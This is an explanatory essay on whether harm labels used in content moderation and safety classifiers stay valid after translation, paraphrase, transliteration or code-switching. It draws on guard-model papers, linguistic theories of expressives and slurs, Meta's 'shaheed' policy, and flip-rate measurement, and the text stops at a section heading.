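# Whether harm labels survive translation, paraphrase, transliteration and code-switching

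## Harm labels and the assumption that they survive rewording

A harm label is a judgment about whether a text falls into a category of harm, such as hate speech, toxicity or a request for dangerous instructions. Moderators at social media companies make these judgments when they decide whether a post stays up. Researchers collect many of them to train and test software that labels text automatically. Chatbot companies use that software to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies.

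Labels are expensive to make, and English has far more of them than most languages do, so people reuse them. A team that has 50,000 labelled English sentences and wants a Hindi classifier can machine-translate the sentences and keep the labels. This works if a change that keeps the meaning of a text also keeps its label. That assumption can fail, even though it seems almost self-evident that an insult in English should also be an insult in Hindi. A label is the result of a procedure with several stages (a policy, some readers, a vote, and often software with a cut-off), and rewording can affect the outcome at more than one of them.

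### From a policy to a label

Harm labels start with a policy, a written account of what counts as harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) sets out nine categories of harm for Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. The category for "unethical acts" includes insults and offensive language along with hate speech and discrimination, so on a literal reading it covers "My landlord is a donkey", an invented and fairly mild insult. Facebook's hate speech rules, according to Engadget in *Facebook's Oversight Board orders a post criticizing the Myanmar coup*, forbid profane insults that target people for their ethnicity, race or national origin, which doesn't include insulting someone as a landlord. The same sentence can therefore have two different labels, each correct under its own policy, even without rewording.

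Next, people called annotators read the texts and label them. Careful readers often disagree, so dataset builders usually ask several annotators about each text and take the majority answer as the label.

Much depends on the question annotators are asked. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling asks for the annotator's own judgment, with a question such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Prescriptive labelling asks the annotator to apply a fixed rule instead, with detailed guidelines and a question such as "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?"

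Suppose three annotators split two to one over the landlord sentence. If they were giving their own opinions, the split shows that opinions differ, and a majority vote discards that information. If they were applying a rule, either someone misapplied it or the rule has a gap, and a majority vote is a reasonable fix. A platform that enforces its own policy needs prescriptive labels, as Röttger and colleagues argue, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the same advice to anyone designing a moderation system.

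Röttger and colleagues complain that dataset builders have mostly left open whether labels should apply a rule or record annotators' own views, so many datasets mix a half-specified rule with those views. If someone copies such a label onto a Hindi translation, it is hard to say whether they have copied the verdict of a rule, which might well hold in Hindi, or the reaction of a few English readers, which might not.

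Software now does much of this labelling. A harm classifier is any automated system that assigns harm labels or scores to text; many are small language models trained further on labelled examples. A guard model is a harm classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) traces the current design to Llama Guard in 2023 and lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard among its successors. An automated judge is a general language model prompted to assign harm labels, usually in an evaluation. The distinction between guard models and automated judges is not sharp. For instance, the larger of the two guard models in *BabelSafe* (2026) accepts user-written safety rules and returns reasons along with its verdict.

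These systems also label training data for other classifiers. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) sorted English prompts and chatbot answers into harm categories using a guard model, Llama Guard 3, and an automated judge, GPT-4o. They resolved conflicts between labels using the dataset's existing labels and a second automated judge. The Qwen3Guard developers combined labels from several versions of their company's own models by voting, and used a small set of human labels as a reference.

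The social media platform X trains its moderation models partly on moderators' labels, "violative or non-violative", according to its *DSA Transparency Report*, a disclosure under European Union law. Posts that the models flag go to a human reviewer or, if the model has been accurate enough in the past, straight to enforcement. Meta has shifted more of its moderation from people to AI systems in 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees complain these systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta rejects the charge.

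Anyone who deploys a classifier also adopts the policy behind its training labels, which may differ from their own. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists this among the persistent problems with moderation data.

Most classifiers first produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and then use a threshold to turn it into a label. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) examines guard models whose score is the probability that a chatbot's answer is safe and whose threshold is 0.5. If one wording of an answer scores 0.52 and another scores 0.48, the label changes from safe to unsafe even though the scores barely differ. Pinneri and Louizos call this a label flip, and the term fits any change of label between two versions of a text, whether a person or a machine assigned the labels.

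The cut-off between safe and unsafe text is a choice. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context or the policy. To find these texts, the developers split their training data in two. On each half they trained a stricter model and a looser one by varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half. They labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed. An operator can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so switching modes changes how all of them are treated even though their wording stays the same.

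### One insult in five forms

Paraphrase, translation, transliteration and code-switching are meant to preserve a text's meaning. The table shows the landlord sentence after each change.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | My landlord is a donkey. |
| Paraphrase | The man I rent from is a donkey. |
| Translation into Hindi | मेरा मकान मालिक गधा है। |
| Romanized Hindi | Mera makaan maalik gadha hai. |
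| Code-switched Hindi and English | Mera landlord gadha hai. |

A paraphrase expresses the same meaning in different words of the same language, and a translation expresses it in another language. The Hindi word *gadha* is the ordinary word for a donkey and, like the English word, a mild name for a fool. Transliteration changes only the script, so the romanized line should be compared with the Hindi line above it, not with the English original. Romanization is transliteration into the Latin alphabet. Hindi has no single agreed romanized spelling in everyday use, so *gadha* may also appear as *gadhaa*.

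Code-switching, which some researchers call code-mixing, combines two or more languages within one text. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) point out that millions of people in South Asia write online in a mix of Hindi and English. They criticize most safety benchmarks for leaving such writing out.

Unlike translations and paraphrases, romanized and code-switched texts are often written that way from the start, with no earlier version in standard script. Developers who train a classifier on standard spelling assume that what it learns will carry over to these texts. The classifier can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text. If an unfamiliar language or script appears in the training data mainly as a disguise for harmful requests, the classifier may learn to treat the script itself as a warning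 sign. *HaloGuard 1.0* also raises this risk.

All four definitions depend on the intention to keep the meaning. They do not settle whether a particular rewriting succeeds, or how much "meaning" covers beyond the bare claim about the landlord.

### Where people rely on it

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, is the clearest example of the assumption. Kumar and colleagues started from WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and chatbot answers, machine-translated it into 16 other languages, and applied each English label to all of its translations. By their count, 1.47 million of the 1.91 million training examples are machine translations. They partly tested the assumption by asking annotators to label both the English source and the translation for 50 items per language. The Qwen3Guard developers likewise translated training material into 15 further languages. At this step,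 they describe checking only the translations, using a scan for mixed languages, an automated judge, and manual review of a random sample. Researchers call training on translated data translate-train.

Paraphrases serve as extra training data in a similar way. Pinneri and Louizos have a language model write several paraphrases of a chatbot's answer, then use the same model to discard those that changed the meaning. The guard model scores the remaining paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos compute a single target from those scores and train the guard model to bring each paraphrase's score closer to it. This stage uses no human labels. The assumption that harm labels survive rewording is built into the training objective, which penalizes any difference in score within the set.

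Benchmarks, the test sets on which developers compare classifiers, are built in similar ways. Kumar and colleagues built theirs, about 29,000 items, by translating the test portion of the same English collection and keeping the original labels. Mustafa and Wu, who reviewed 37 benchmarks, describe translation from English as the dominant way of producing the data. MultiJail, one of those benchmarks, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. A wrong label may do more harm in a benchmark than in training data, because it counts a classifier's right answer as a mistake. A few wrong labels among a million training examples might make little difference.

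Moderation uses the assumption in the opposite direction. A system translates a post into English, a reviewer or classifier labels the translation, and the original post then gets that label. Translating at the moment of use is called translate-test. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) distinguish two automated versions, one that runs an ordinary toxicity classifier on the translation and one that uses an automated judge.

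Human moderators also work from translations. Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, draw on a leaked company document from 2022 that shows Facebook putting borderline posts through Google Translate so that English-speaking reviewers could decide on them. Snap's European Union transparency report (2024), covering the second half of 2023, mentions "translation services" for when the company's moderators need additional language support.

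### Four reasons for a flip

If the English landlord sentence were labeled "insult" and the Hindi version "harmless", the difference could have several distinct causes, alone or together.

The reader may have applied a different standard. A Hindi-speaking annotator may know *gadha* as something parents call their children and let it pass, while an English-speaking annotator finds "donkey" rude. Neither is mistaken if the question was what they personally felt. A fixed rule reduces this kind of disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to decide what counts as insulting, and Röttger and colleagues concede that guidelines always leave gaps that annotators must fill with personal judgment.

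Alternatively, the translation system may have changed the text, rendering "donkey" as something coarser or as the name of the animal with no hint of an insult. In the leaked document that Lien and Vishwanath used, a Chinese post appears in English as "Monkey", but one of the researchers, a native Mandarin speaker, says it means "You go die". A reviewer who saw nothing wrong with "Monkey" would have read the English correctly but missed the meaning of the original.

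Smaller shifts in wording can matter as much. The Oversight Board (2022), an independent body that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, considered a post from Myanmar that the company had removed as hate speech. Facebook translated part of the post as "something's wrong with Muslims psychologically", while the Board's translators proposed "[t]hose male Muslims have something wrong in their mindset". The company's rule forbade generalising about a religion, as the first wording does, but the second could refer to particular men. Engadget reported that in another case from Myanmar, four reviewers who relied on Facebook's translation took a Burmese post for an attack on Chinese people. The Board found that the post was aimed at a state and had it restored.

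A third possibility is that the classifier erred. The Hindi and English sentences mean the same thing, and a competent reader applying the policy would give them the same label, but the classifier's scores for them fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Perhaps it was trained on too little Hindi, or came to depend on one English word.

Finally, the label might have changed even without a rewording. An annotator who sees the same English sentence on Monday and again on Friday may label it differently. Automated judges can do this too, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. This is called repeat disagreement, and its rate is the baseline for any claim that a rewording caused a label to flip.

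Retraining the classifier addresses only its own errors. It will not repair a bad translation or settle whether *gadha* should count as an insult under a policy written with English in mind. The remedy for repeat disagreement is to collect more votes on each text or exclude the doubtful texts.

When a label flips because of the reader's standard or the translator's wording, the correct label may have changed too. Bell and colleagues warn of this as label drift, which they attribute to the subjectivity of toxicity labels and the influence of cultural norms on them. Label drift also means that an unchanged label may be wrong. If a translator has turned "donkey" into an obscenity and the policy forbids obscenities, a classifier that still returns "harmless" has mislabelled the new sentence, but the error would not appear in a count of flips.

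## What a meaning-preserving change keeps and what it loses

People who copy labels from one version of a text to another seldom say why that should work, but their argument is easy to reconstruct:

1. Whether a text is harmful depends only on its meaning.
2. Translation, paraphrase, transliteration and code-switching preserve meaning.
3. Therefore they preserve the harm label.

The argument that harm labels survive rewording has two premises, that harm depends on meaning and that rewording preserves meaning, and it works only if "meaning" has the same sense in both. Competent rewordings preserve meaning in the narrow sense of making the same claims, which is what people usually check in a translation. But harm often depends on more than a text's claims. "My landlord is a fool" and "My landlord is a fucking fool" make the same claim about the landlord, yet a rule against profanity covers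 only the second. If "meaning" also includes contempt, tone and what the writer is doing with the sentence, it becomes believable that harm depends on meaning but doubtful that rewording preserves it, since a rewording can easily alter any of those.

The argument works only if a single sense of "meaning" both determines the label and survives rewording. Such a sense exists for some policies. For example, whether a text gives bomb-making instructions depends mainly on its chemistry, which stays the same when the text is translated into Hindi. Such a sense is much harder to find for a rule against insults.

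### Kinds of meaning

The propositional content of a sentence, which linguists also call descriptive content, is what has to be true for the sentence to be true. An accurate Hindi translation of "My landlord is German" keeps that content, so it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the English sentence.

Expressive content is the feeling that a speaker conveys with words like "damn" or "bastard". "The damn dog" refers to the same dog as "the dog". In *The expressive dimension*, the linguist Christopher Potts treats this content as a separate dimension from description. The handbook chapter *Expressive meaning* finds the same split earlier, in the work of Roman Jakobson, who distinguished language that conveys the speaker's attitude from language that refers to things.

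Grammar provides some evidence for the distinction. In the English construction "rain or no rain", the two halves have to match. Potts, Alonso-Ovalle and colleagues (2008) point out in *Expressives and identity conditions* that people accept "rain or no damn rain" but not "rain or no terrible rain". "Terrible" breaks the match because, unlike "damn", it describes the rain. Hindi has a similar construction, in which a speaker can say the equivalent of "The man that you were talking with so nicely, that bastard is suing me", but can't replace "that bastard" with "that teacher".

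So in one defensible sense, "that man" and "that bastard" mean the same thing, although a moderator might remove a post for using the second but not the first. Potts and colleagues were studying grammar, however, not how annotators interpret an instruction to keep the meaning.

They also give the Japanese example *yomi-yagatta*, a verb form that means "read" in the past tense and conveys contempt for the person who read. Translating it as "The guy read" keeps the claim but loses the contempt. "That idiot read" restores some of the contempt, but only by adding an insult that the Japanese verb doesn't contain.

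Register, or level of formality, can change even when the words stay the same. Romanizing a Hindi sentence keeps every word but can make it look like a chat message instead of a newspaper. Spelling can also carry tone. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025), annotators reviewed Malay translations of Singlish, a colloquial Singaporean blend of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They often replaced standard spellings with colloquial ones that better caught the tone of the original.

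A text also has implied meaning, which readers have to infer. "My neighbours are German, so I lock up my bicycle" implies that Germans steal, but a reader who has never met that stereotype may find an accurate translation puzzling. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) includes 50 to 100 prompts in most of its languages that depend on such local knowledge. The prompts had to contain no profanity, relate to the local culture and be hard to translate into English. According to the paper, such texts are hard to translate because a translator can't convey the nuance without also explaining why it is harmful. One example is "What is the role of a monarch in a country?", which sounds like a homework question in English but touches on a highly sensitive subject in Thailand.

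Finally, writing a sentence is also an act. "I know where you live" is a threat from a stranger but not from a friend offering a lift. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes insulting words from the act of insulting, and notes that the act doesn't require language. The act depends on the speaker, the audience and the occasion, which a dataset of isolated sentences usually leaves out. If harm depends on the act, identical sentences posted by two people can deserve different labels, so the premise about harm fails even without rewording.

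### What theories of slurs predict

Slurs are a good test because many have a neutral counterpart, a word for the same people that isn't derogatory. "Boche" is an old slur for Germans, familiar from the First World War. Philosophers disagree about how "My landlord is a Boche" differs from "My landlord is German".

If Potts's theory covers slurs, "Boche" describes the landlord as German and separately expresses contempt. The neutral word keeps the description and drops the contempt. A longer paraphrase, such as "My landlord is German and I despise Germans", would help only partly. Potts observes that speakers struggle to say what expressive words mean, and Mildenberger, in *Expressives, Majoratives, and Ineffability*, quotes him as holding that descriptive paraphrases never fully satisfy them. The paraphrase has this limit even if *Descriptive ineffability reconsidered* (2016) is right that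 the difficulty is a poor test for expressive meaning, since people have the same trouble with "the" and "but".

It is unclear whether the theory covers slurs. *Expressive presuppositions* takes Potts's earlier work to apply to at least one ethnic slur, but analyses such words as presupposing something about the speaker's state of mind. Potts's *Expressives and the limits of compositionality* (2013) makes no claims about slurs. Hedger's *The Semantics of Racial Slurs* applies a stronger expressive theory, in which slurs express contempt and describe nothing. Many sentences containing slurs are then neither true nor false. This would explain why an ordinary speaker refuses to call such a sentence true but accepts it when the neutral word replaces the slur.

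Christopher Hom argues that derogation is part of a slur's literal meaning. To call someone a slur is to attribute a complex property to them, roughly that they deserve discriminatory treatment because of bad qualities that come with their ethnicity. Under this view, nobody has that property, so "My landlord is a Boche" is false even if the landlord is German. Replacing "Boche" with "German" would then make the sentence true.

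The details of the property a slur expresses come from the stereotypes and practices of a particular racist institution, so a faithful translation needs a word with a similar history. Hom (2025) answers critics who doubt that anyone can spell out, for every derogatory word, what its users commit themselves to. A translator whose language has no matching slur has to spell out those commitments.

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore reject both approaches. They hold that slurs offend because people have prohibited them, and that the more strongly people prohibit a word, the more its use offends. On their view, "Boche" and "German" have the same linguistic properties. Few specialists have accepted this view, according to *Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022), which proposes as a compromise that the taboo on using a slur is part of its conventional meaning.

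In *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations*, Lepore (2022) later attributed the offence instead to negative associations that particular sounds or spellings trigger. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, note that a slur offends even when quoted, which fits this view. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, replies that a sound or spelling offends because people recognize a particular word in it.

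This dispute matters for transliteration. If Antony is right, a slur in an unfamiliar script should offend anyone who recognizes the word. On Lepore's view, the offense depends largely on which associations the new spelling has picked up, or on whether readers sound it out and react to the sound.

| Theory | Slur replaced with a neutral term | Slur translated into another language |
|---|---|---|
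| Expressive content (Potts, extended to slurs) | Same description, contempt gone | Contempt survives if the other language has an equally contemptuous word |
| Descriptive content (Hom) | A different claim, which may be true where the original was false | Claim survives if the new word draws on similar stereotypes and practices |
| Prohibition (Anderson and Lepore) | Same meaning, prohibited word gone | Offence depends on whether speakers of the other language prohibit the new word |
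| Spoken or written form (Lepore's later view) | Offending form gone | Offence depends on the associations of the new form |

All four theories allow the label to change when a neutral term replaces the slur, but they disagree about which premise is false. For Potts and Hom, the swap loses some meaning, so the premise about rewording is false. Anderson and Lepore's theory is a bigger problem for anyone who copies labels, because the swap would keep the slur's linguistic meaning, in both the broad and narrow senses, and still remove the offence. On all four theories, the result of translating a slur is uncertain because it depends on facts about the other language that can't be learned from the English label.

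### Rewriting that removes the label on purpose

Detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence so that it is no longer toxic. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of toxic sentences and clean rewrites in German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese. The rewrites had to be non-toxic, preserve as much content as possible and read as fluently as the originals. The Hindi annotators were asked to rewrite each post while "keeping the meaning of the original post unchanged".

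A dataset builder could give a translator the same instruction and then copy the labels across, but here every successful pair flips the label by design. One German example changes "What a shitty year" to "What a bad year". In a Hindi example, the annotator replaced an obscene noun with the word for "people". This is much like replacing "bastard" with "man", which in Hindi grammar does not count as a change of descriptive content.

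Nobody can assume that an ordinary paraphrase or machine translation keeps meaning in the broad sense, which includes vulgarity. So objecting that these annotators changed the meaning when they removed the vulgarity doesn't support label copying.

The counterexample is limited because Dementieva and colleagues define toxicity as vulgar or profane language, excluding deep insults and hatred toward people or groups. Their rewrites are clean only by that definition. In the Amharic example, "filth" is changed to "not a good person", which a stricter policy might still count as an insult.

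The annotators also failed to detoxify many sentences. They succeeded with 1,103 of 3,521 sentences in German (31%), 1,007 of 2,328 in Hindi (43%) and 1,181 of 2,100 in Arabic (56%). These shares are weak evidence about the languages themselves, because the source datasets differed. The German sentences, for instance, came from datasets of offensive posts and hate speech, mostly about politics. The Chinese annotators could mark a sentence as "toxic and cannot be rewritten", an option the researchers added after noticing that some texts have no non-toxic version. Presumably, many of those sentences are harmful because of what they claim, and would remain harmful if paraphrased politely.

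This matters for automatic checks on paraphrases, like the language model that Pinneri and Louizos use as a filter. Its instructions use the word "meaning", which may or may not include tone. The model will let a detoxified paraphrase through if it compares only the claims, but may discard the paraphrase if it also compares tone.

### Hard cases

Suppose a translator is putting "My landlord is a Boche" into a language that has no slur for Germans. She could write "German" and lose the insult, or write "damned German" and keep an insult but lose the slur's history. She could keep "Boche" as a foreign word, which many readers wouldn't recognize. Or she could use a local slur for another group of foreigners, which keeps the hostility but aims it at the wrong people. Facebook's rule against profane insults based on ethnicity or national origin would clearly not cover the version with "German",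 but might well cover the one with the local slur. Each choice is defensible as a translation, and the original sentence's harm label can't be right for all of them.

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the targeted group have taken up for themselves. Many English speakers now call themselves "queer" with pride, although the word was long an insult and some people still hear it as one. Antony mentions that reclaimed slurs in general can still give offence. A translator who renders "I'm queer" with another language's homophobic slur may turn a self-description into abuse. That language's neutral word for "gay" avoids this but loses the defiance. The English label "harmless" was correct partly because of who was speaking, which can't be determined from the words or a dictionary.

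Many policies allow users to quote a slur when reporting that a neighbour shouted it at them. The quotation may still offend readers. Stojnić and Lepore point out that even scholarly works on slurs often open with an apology for printing the words. Translating the quoted slur as "an ethnic insult" would then change the answer to a descriptive question ("Do you find this offensive?") but not to a prescriptive one ("Does this break the policy?").

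Paraphrasing a quotation can change whose contempt readers hear. In "Anna said, 'That bastard John is late,'" the contempt is Anna's. In "Anna said that that bastard John is late," many readers will hear it as the writer's own. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, describes this pattern, in which the attitude belongs to the speaker of the whole sentence, however deeply the expressive word is embedded. *Expressive presuppositions* allows that the attitude sometimes belongs to someone else. Either way, a paraphrase that only removes the quotation marks can make a reporter look abusive.

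Irony can express criticism in kind words. "My landlord is a saint, he only cut off the heating twice" is a complaint. A literal translation keeps the praise and relies on the reader to recognize the irony. A paraphrase that states the point openly ("My landlord is a bad man") is easier to label but makes the implied accusation explicit. A policy that covers only explicit insults would apply to the paraphrase but not the translation.

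### The case of "shaheed"

For years, Meta applied an argument much like the three-step one to the Arabic word *shaheed*. Its policy on dangerous organizations and individuals banned praise for people on an internal list that includes terrorists and members of hate groups. The policy counted calling someone on the list a "martyr" in English as praise, and gave "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr" as an example. Because "martyr" is the usual translation of *shaheed*, Meta presumed that *shaheed* was praise too and removed posts that used it for anyone on the list.

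When Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board for advice, it conceded that *shaheed* has no direct English equivalent. The company believed that the word accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but it based this on the impressions of policy experts and reviewers, not a statistical analysis.

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) rejected the presumption. *Shaheed* can mean bearing witness. It is also a personal name, and people use it for soldiers and for victims of violence or natural disasters. New Zealand's government used the plural, *shuhada*, for the people killed in the Christchurch shooting. Meta's rule would remove even a complaint about the state of a road if the road's name combined *shaheed* with the name of a listed person.

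The Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts made after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 that contained the word, and only two supported Hamas. The study couldn't include posts that Meta had already removed, so it probably understates the hostile uses. The Board accepted that some people use the word to glorify killers.

The Board's comments on translation apply well beyond *shaheed*. Meta had illustrated its rule in Arabic by translating the English example about a convicted terrorist, with *shaheed* for "martyr". The Board granted that this wasn't necessarily a bad translation of that sentence, but objected to treating one sentence as proof that the two words always match. It also warned against applying its conclusions about *shaheed* to "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings in English. A label that is right for one of these words may therefore be wrong for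 the other, even though each is the other's standard translation.

The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain a sign of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, Meta should make exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024) records that the company tested this approach on real posts before committing, in July 2024, to implementing it in full.

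CyberWell warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that a looser rule could promote violent and pro-terror content. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) cites an evaluation by the Board's data team, which found that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" with over 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. This suggests the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, but it doesn't show how much of the new speech was harmless, which is what CyberWell and the Board disagree about.

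### Harm in information and harm in expression

Some texts are dangerous because of what a reader can learn from them. A recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous in polite prose, romanized Hindi or a mixture of Hindi and English, as long as the quantities and steps stay the same. Other texts, most clearly insults, do harm through the way they address or describe someone.

Detoxification suggests a rough way to tell these apart, which is to ask whether a competent writer could produce a version that makes the same claims and does no harm. The writer can at least remove the profanity from "My landlord is a fucking fool", but no rewording will make the recipe harmless. Much hate speech falls between the two. A post that calls for driving Germans out of a town would still do so with every swear word removed.

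For informational harm, the label should stay the same under any faithful rewording. The narrow sense of "meaning" is enough to determine the label, so both premises can be true together. If the label changes, either the classifier has made a mistake or the translation has garbled the instructions. Requests are more complicated because their harmfulness can depend on purpose. A chemist and a poisoner may ask about the same compound in the same words. But that uncertainty exists before translation, so it gives no special reason to expect the label to change.

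For expressive harm, the label should depend on the force of the new wording, even if that reverses the original label. For example, an insult that becomes a mild tease in translation should no longer be labeled harmful.

Training methods ought to treat these two kinds of harm differently. Pushing all paraphrases toward one score, as Pinneri and Louizos do, is sensible for recipes, but with insults it could teach a model to ignore the difference between rude and civil wording. A bare "unsafe" label doesn't record the kind of harm, so a developer who wants to make this distinction has to identify it first.

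### Translating the force as well as the content

A translator might object that most of these problems come from bad translation, since good translators have always tried to convey more than propositional content. Eugene Nida, an influential theorist of Bible translation, used the term "dynamic equivalence" for translation that aims to affect its readers much as the original affected its own. Commercial translators call it "transcreation" when they rework a text for another culture, changing names and references where necessary. If translation means this, the premise about rewording could be true in the broad sense, and the argument might succeed.

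To build RTP-LX, a corpus in 28 languages, de Wynter and colleagues had professionals transcreate 1,000 English prompts drawn from Reddit posts. The translators saw how each prompt originally continued so that they could preserve its intent, and the researchers encouraged them to use the closest cultural equivalent. For example, Toussaint Louverture could replace George Washington in the version for Haiti.

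A sentence about Louverture doesn't make the same claim as one about Washington, so the translator has given up some propositional content to keep the force. That is reasonable for an insult but a bad choice for a recipe. De Wynter and colleagues had people annotate the whole corpus rather than relying on transcreation to preserve the labels.

Ge and colleagues used language models to translate Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and tried to keep both the content and the level of harmfulness. Annotators reviewed candidate translations of 20 sentences over three rounds and settled on the best version of each. The researchers then used these as examples in the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and asked other annotators to rate 200 of its translations from 1 to 5 for how accurately they conveyed meaning and tone.

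| Language | GPT-4o mini's translations | Human-approved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 2.49 | 3.30 |

In Chinese and Malay, the model came close to the human-approved versions. In Tamil, annotators found many outputs emotionally flat even when the meaning was right, with insults softened or replaced with polite words. Even the human-approved Tamil versions scored only 3.30. Ge and colleagues think this is partly because some Singlish slang and loanwords have no direct Tamil equivalent.

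The scores are rough evidence, because a single rating covered both meaning and tone, and only two people rated the Tamil. The volunteers who chose the examples came from public-sector organizations and tended to tone down harmful language. Still, according to the comments on the Tamil output, the content was correct but the force was missing, which is the gap between the two senses of "meaning".

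The translator's reply is right about what skilled people can sometimes do, but it supports copying labels less than it seems to. To make a Tamil insult as offensive as the Singlish one, the translator has to judge how offensive each one is, and that is already a harm judgment about the new text. If the label still fits the translation, it is because someone who knew both languages assessed the translation for harm, which is the work that copying the label was supposed to save.

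## How the stability of a label is measured

The simplest way to check whether harm labels survive rewording is to count the ones that don't. Let f be a labeller, which could be a person, a panel of annotators or a classifier, and let T be a change such as translation into Hindi. For each text x in a test set, compare f(x), the label of the original, with f(T(x)), the label of the changed version. The flip rate is the share of texts for which they differ:

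flip rate = (number of texts with f(x) ≠ f(T(x))) ÷ (number of texts)

If a classifier changes its label on 70 of 1,000 sentences after translation, its flip rate is 7%. This measure assumes that the same labeller reads both versions. That is easy to arrange with software but often impossible with people, since an annotator who reads no Hindi can't label a Hindi translation. If different groups of people label the two versions, the flip rate also includes any difference in how the groups label.

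A low flip rate doesn't mean that the labels are right, because a classifier that calls everything harmless never flips. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) also makes this point, and uses the flip rate to study guard models. It attaches Wikipedia passages to harmful requests, rather than rewording them, and checks whether the verdict changes.

The flip rate also depends on the test set. The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested rarely flipped on answers they had scored confidently safe, but often flipped on answers near the threshold. A test set of cake recipes will therefore produce fewer flips than a test set of borderline jokes, even with the same classifier and translator.

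### Labels that change on their own

If a labeller errs with probability e on each yes-or-no question, and its errors are independent, two labellings of the same unchanged text will differ when exactly one of them is wrong. The expected repeat disagreement is therefore 2e(1 − e). A labeller that is right 95% of the time would disagree with itself on 9.5% of texts, and one that is right 90% of the time would do so on 18%. A flip rate of 10% after translation might therefore be a serious problem, or it might come entirely from the labeller's own errors.

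The formula 2e(1 − e) treats every text as equally difficult, which is unrealistic. A labeller that always labels 90% of texts correctly and tosses a coin for the rest also has an error rate of 5%, but it disagrees with itself on only 5% of texts, because half of the coin tosses match. If errors are independent, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on self-disagreement, and finding the actual rate requires labelling the same texts again.

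Automated judges are much less consistent on some items than on others. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 paper on repeated trials, covers more than 10,000 judgments, including some in which judges picked the better of two answers. The mean flip rate on those choices was 14%, but the rate reached 56% on one question. The judges assessed quality, not harm, so these rates may not apply to harm labels.

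Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied automated judges that decide whether an AI agent's actions broke a safety policy. They reworded the policy, not the text under judgment, in ways that three annotators had certified as equivalent. They also ran each identical prompt three times and counted how often pairs of verdicts differed. The verdicts varied even with the judges' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. They subtracted this repeat disagreement from the flip rate and called the remainder the excess flip rate. The same subtraction would work equally well for a reworded text.

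| Judge | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.9% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.3% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Each flip rate in the table is the sum of the other two columns. On flip rate alone, GPT-5.4-mini looks nearly as fragile as Gemini 3 Flash and much more fragile than Claude Haiku 4.5. After the subtraction, however, GPT-5.4-mini's excess is too small to distinguish from zero, while Claude Haiku 4.5's excess is large enough to distinguish.

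Subtracting the repeat disagreement from the flip rate slightly understates the effect of a rewording, because a chance error sometimes cancels a real change. Let r be the repeat disagreement and d the share of texts on which the rewording changes the labeller's settled answer. If chance errors are independent and equally common in both versions, the expected flip rate is r + d(1 − 2r). With a flip rate of 12% and repeat disagreement of 9.5%, subtraction gives an effect of 2.5%, and solving for d gives 3.1%.

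The baseline also has to use the same procedure as the labels it is compared with. Human labels are usually majority votes, which are more stable than single opinions. If each annotator errs independently 5% of the time, two annotators disagree on 9.5% of texts. A majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and two such majorities disagree on about 1.4% of texts. Subtracting the single-annotator figure from a flip rate between majority labels could therefore erase a real effect.

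A single earlier verdict isn't a sufficient baseline. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict on a noisy text with the same judge's verdict on the clean text, and argues that this factors out the inconsistency judges show even on clean input. The method does prevent differences in accuracy between judges from affecting the comparison. But the verdict on the clean text might have been different on another run, so the count of changed verdicts still includes disagreement between repeated runs.

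### Agreement beyond chance

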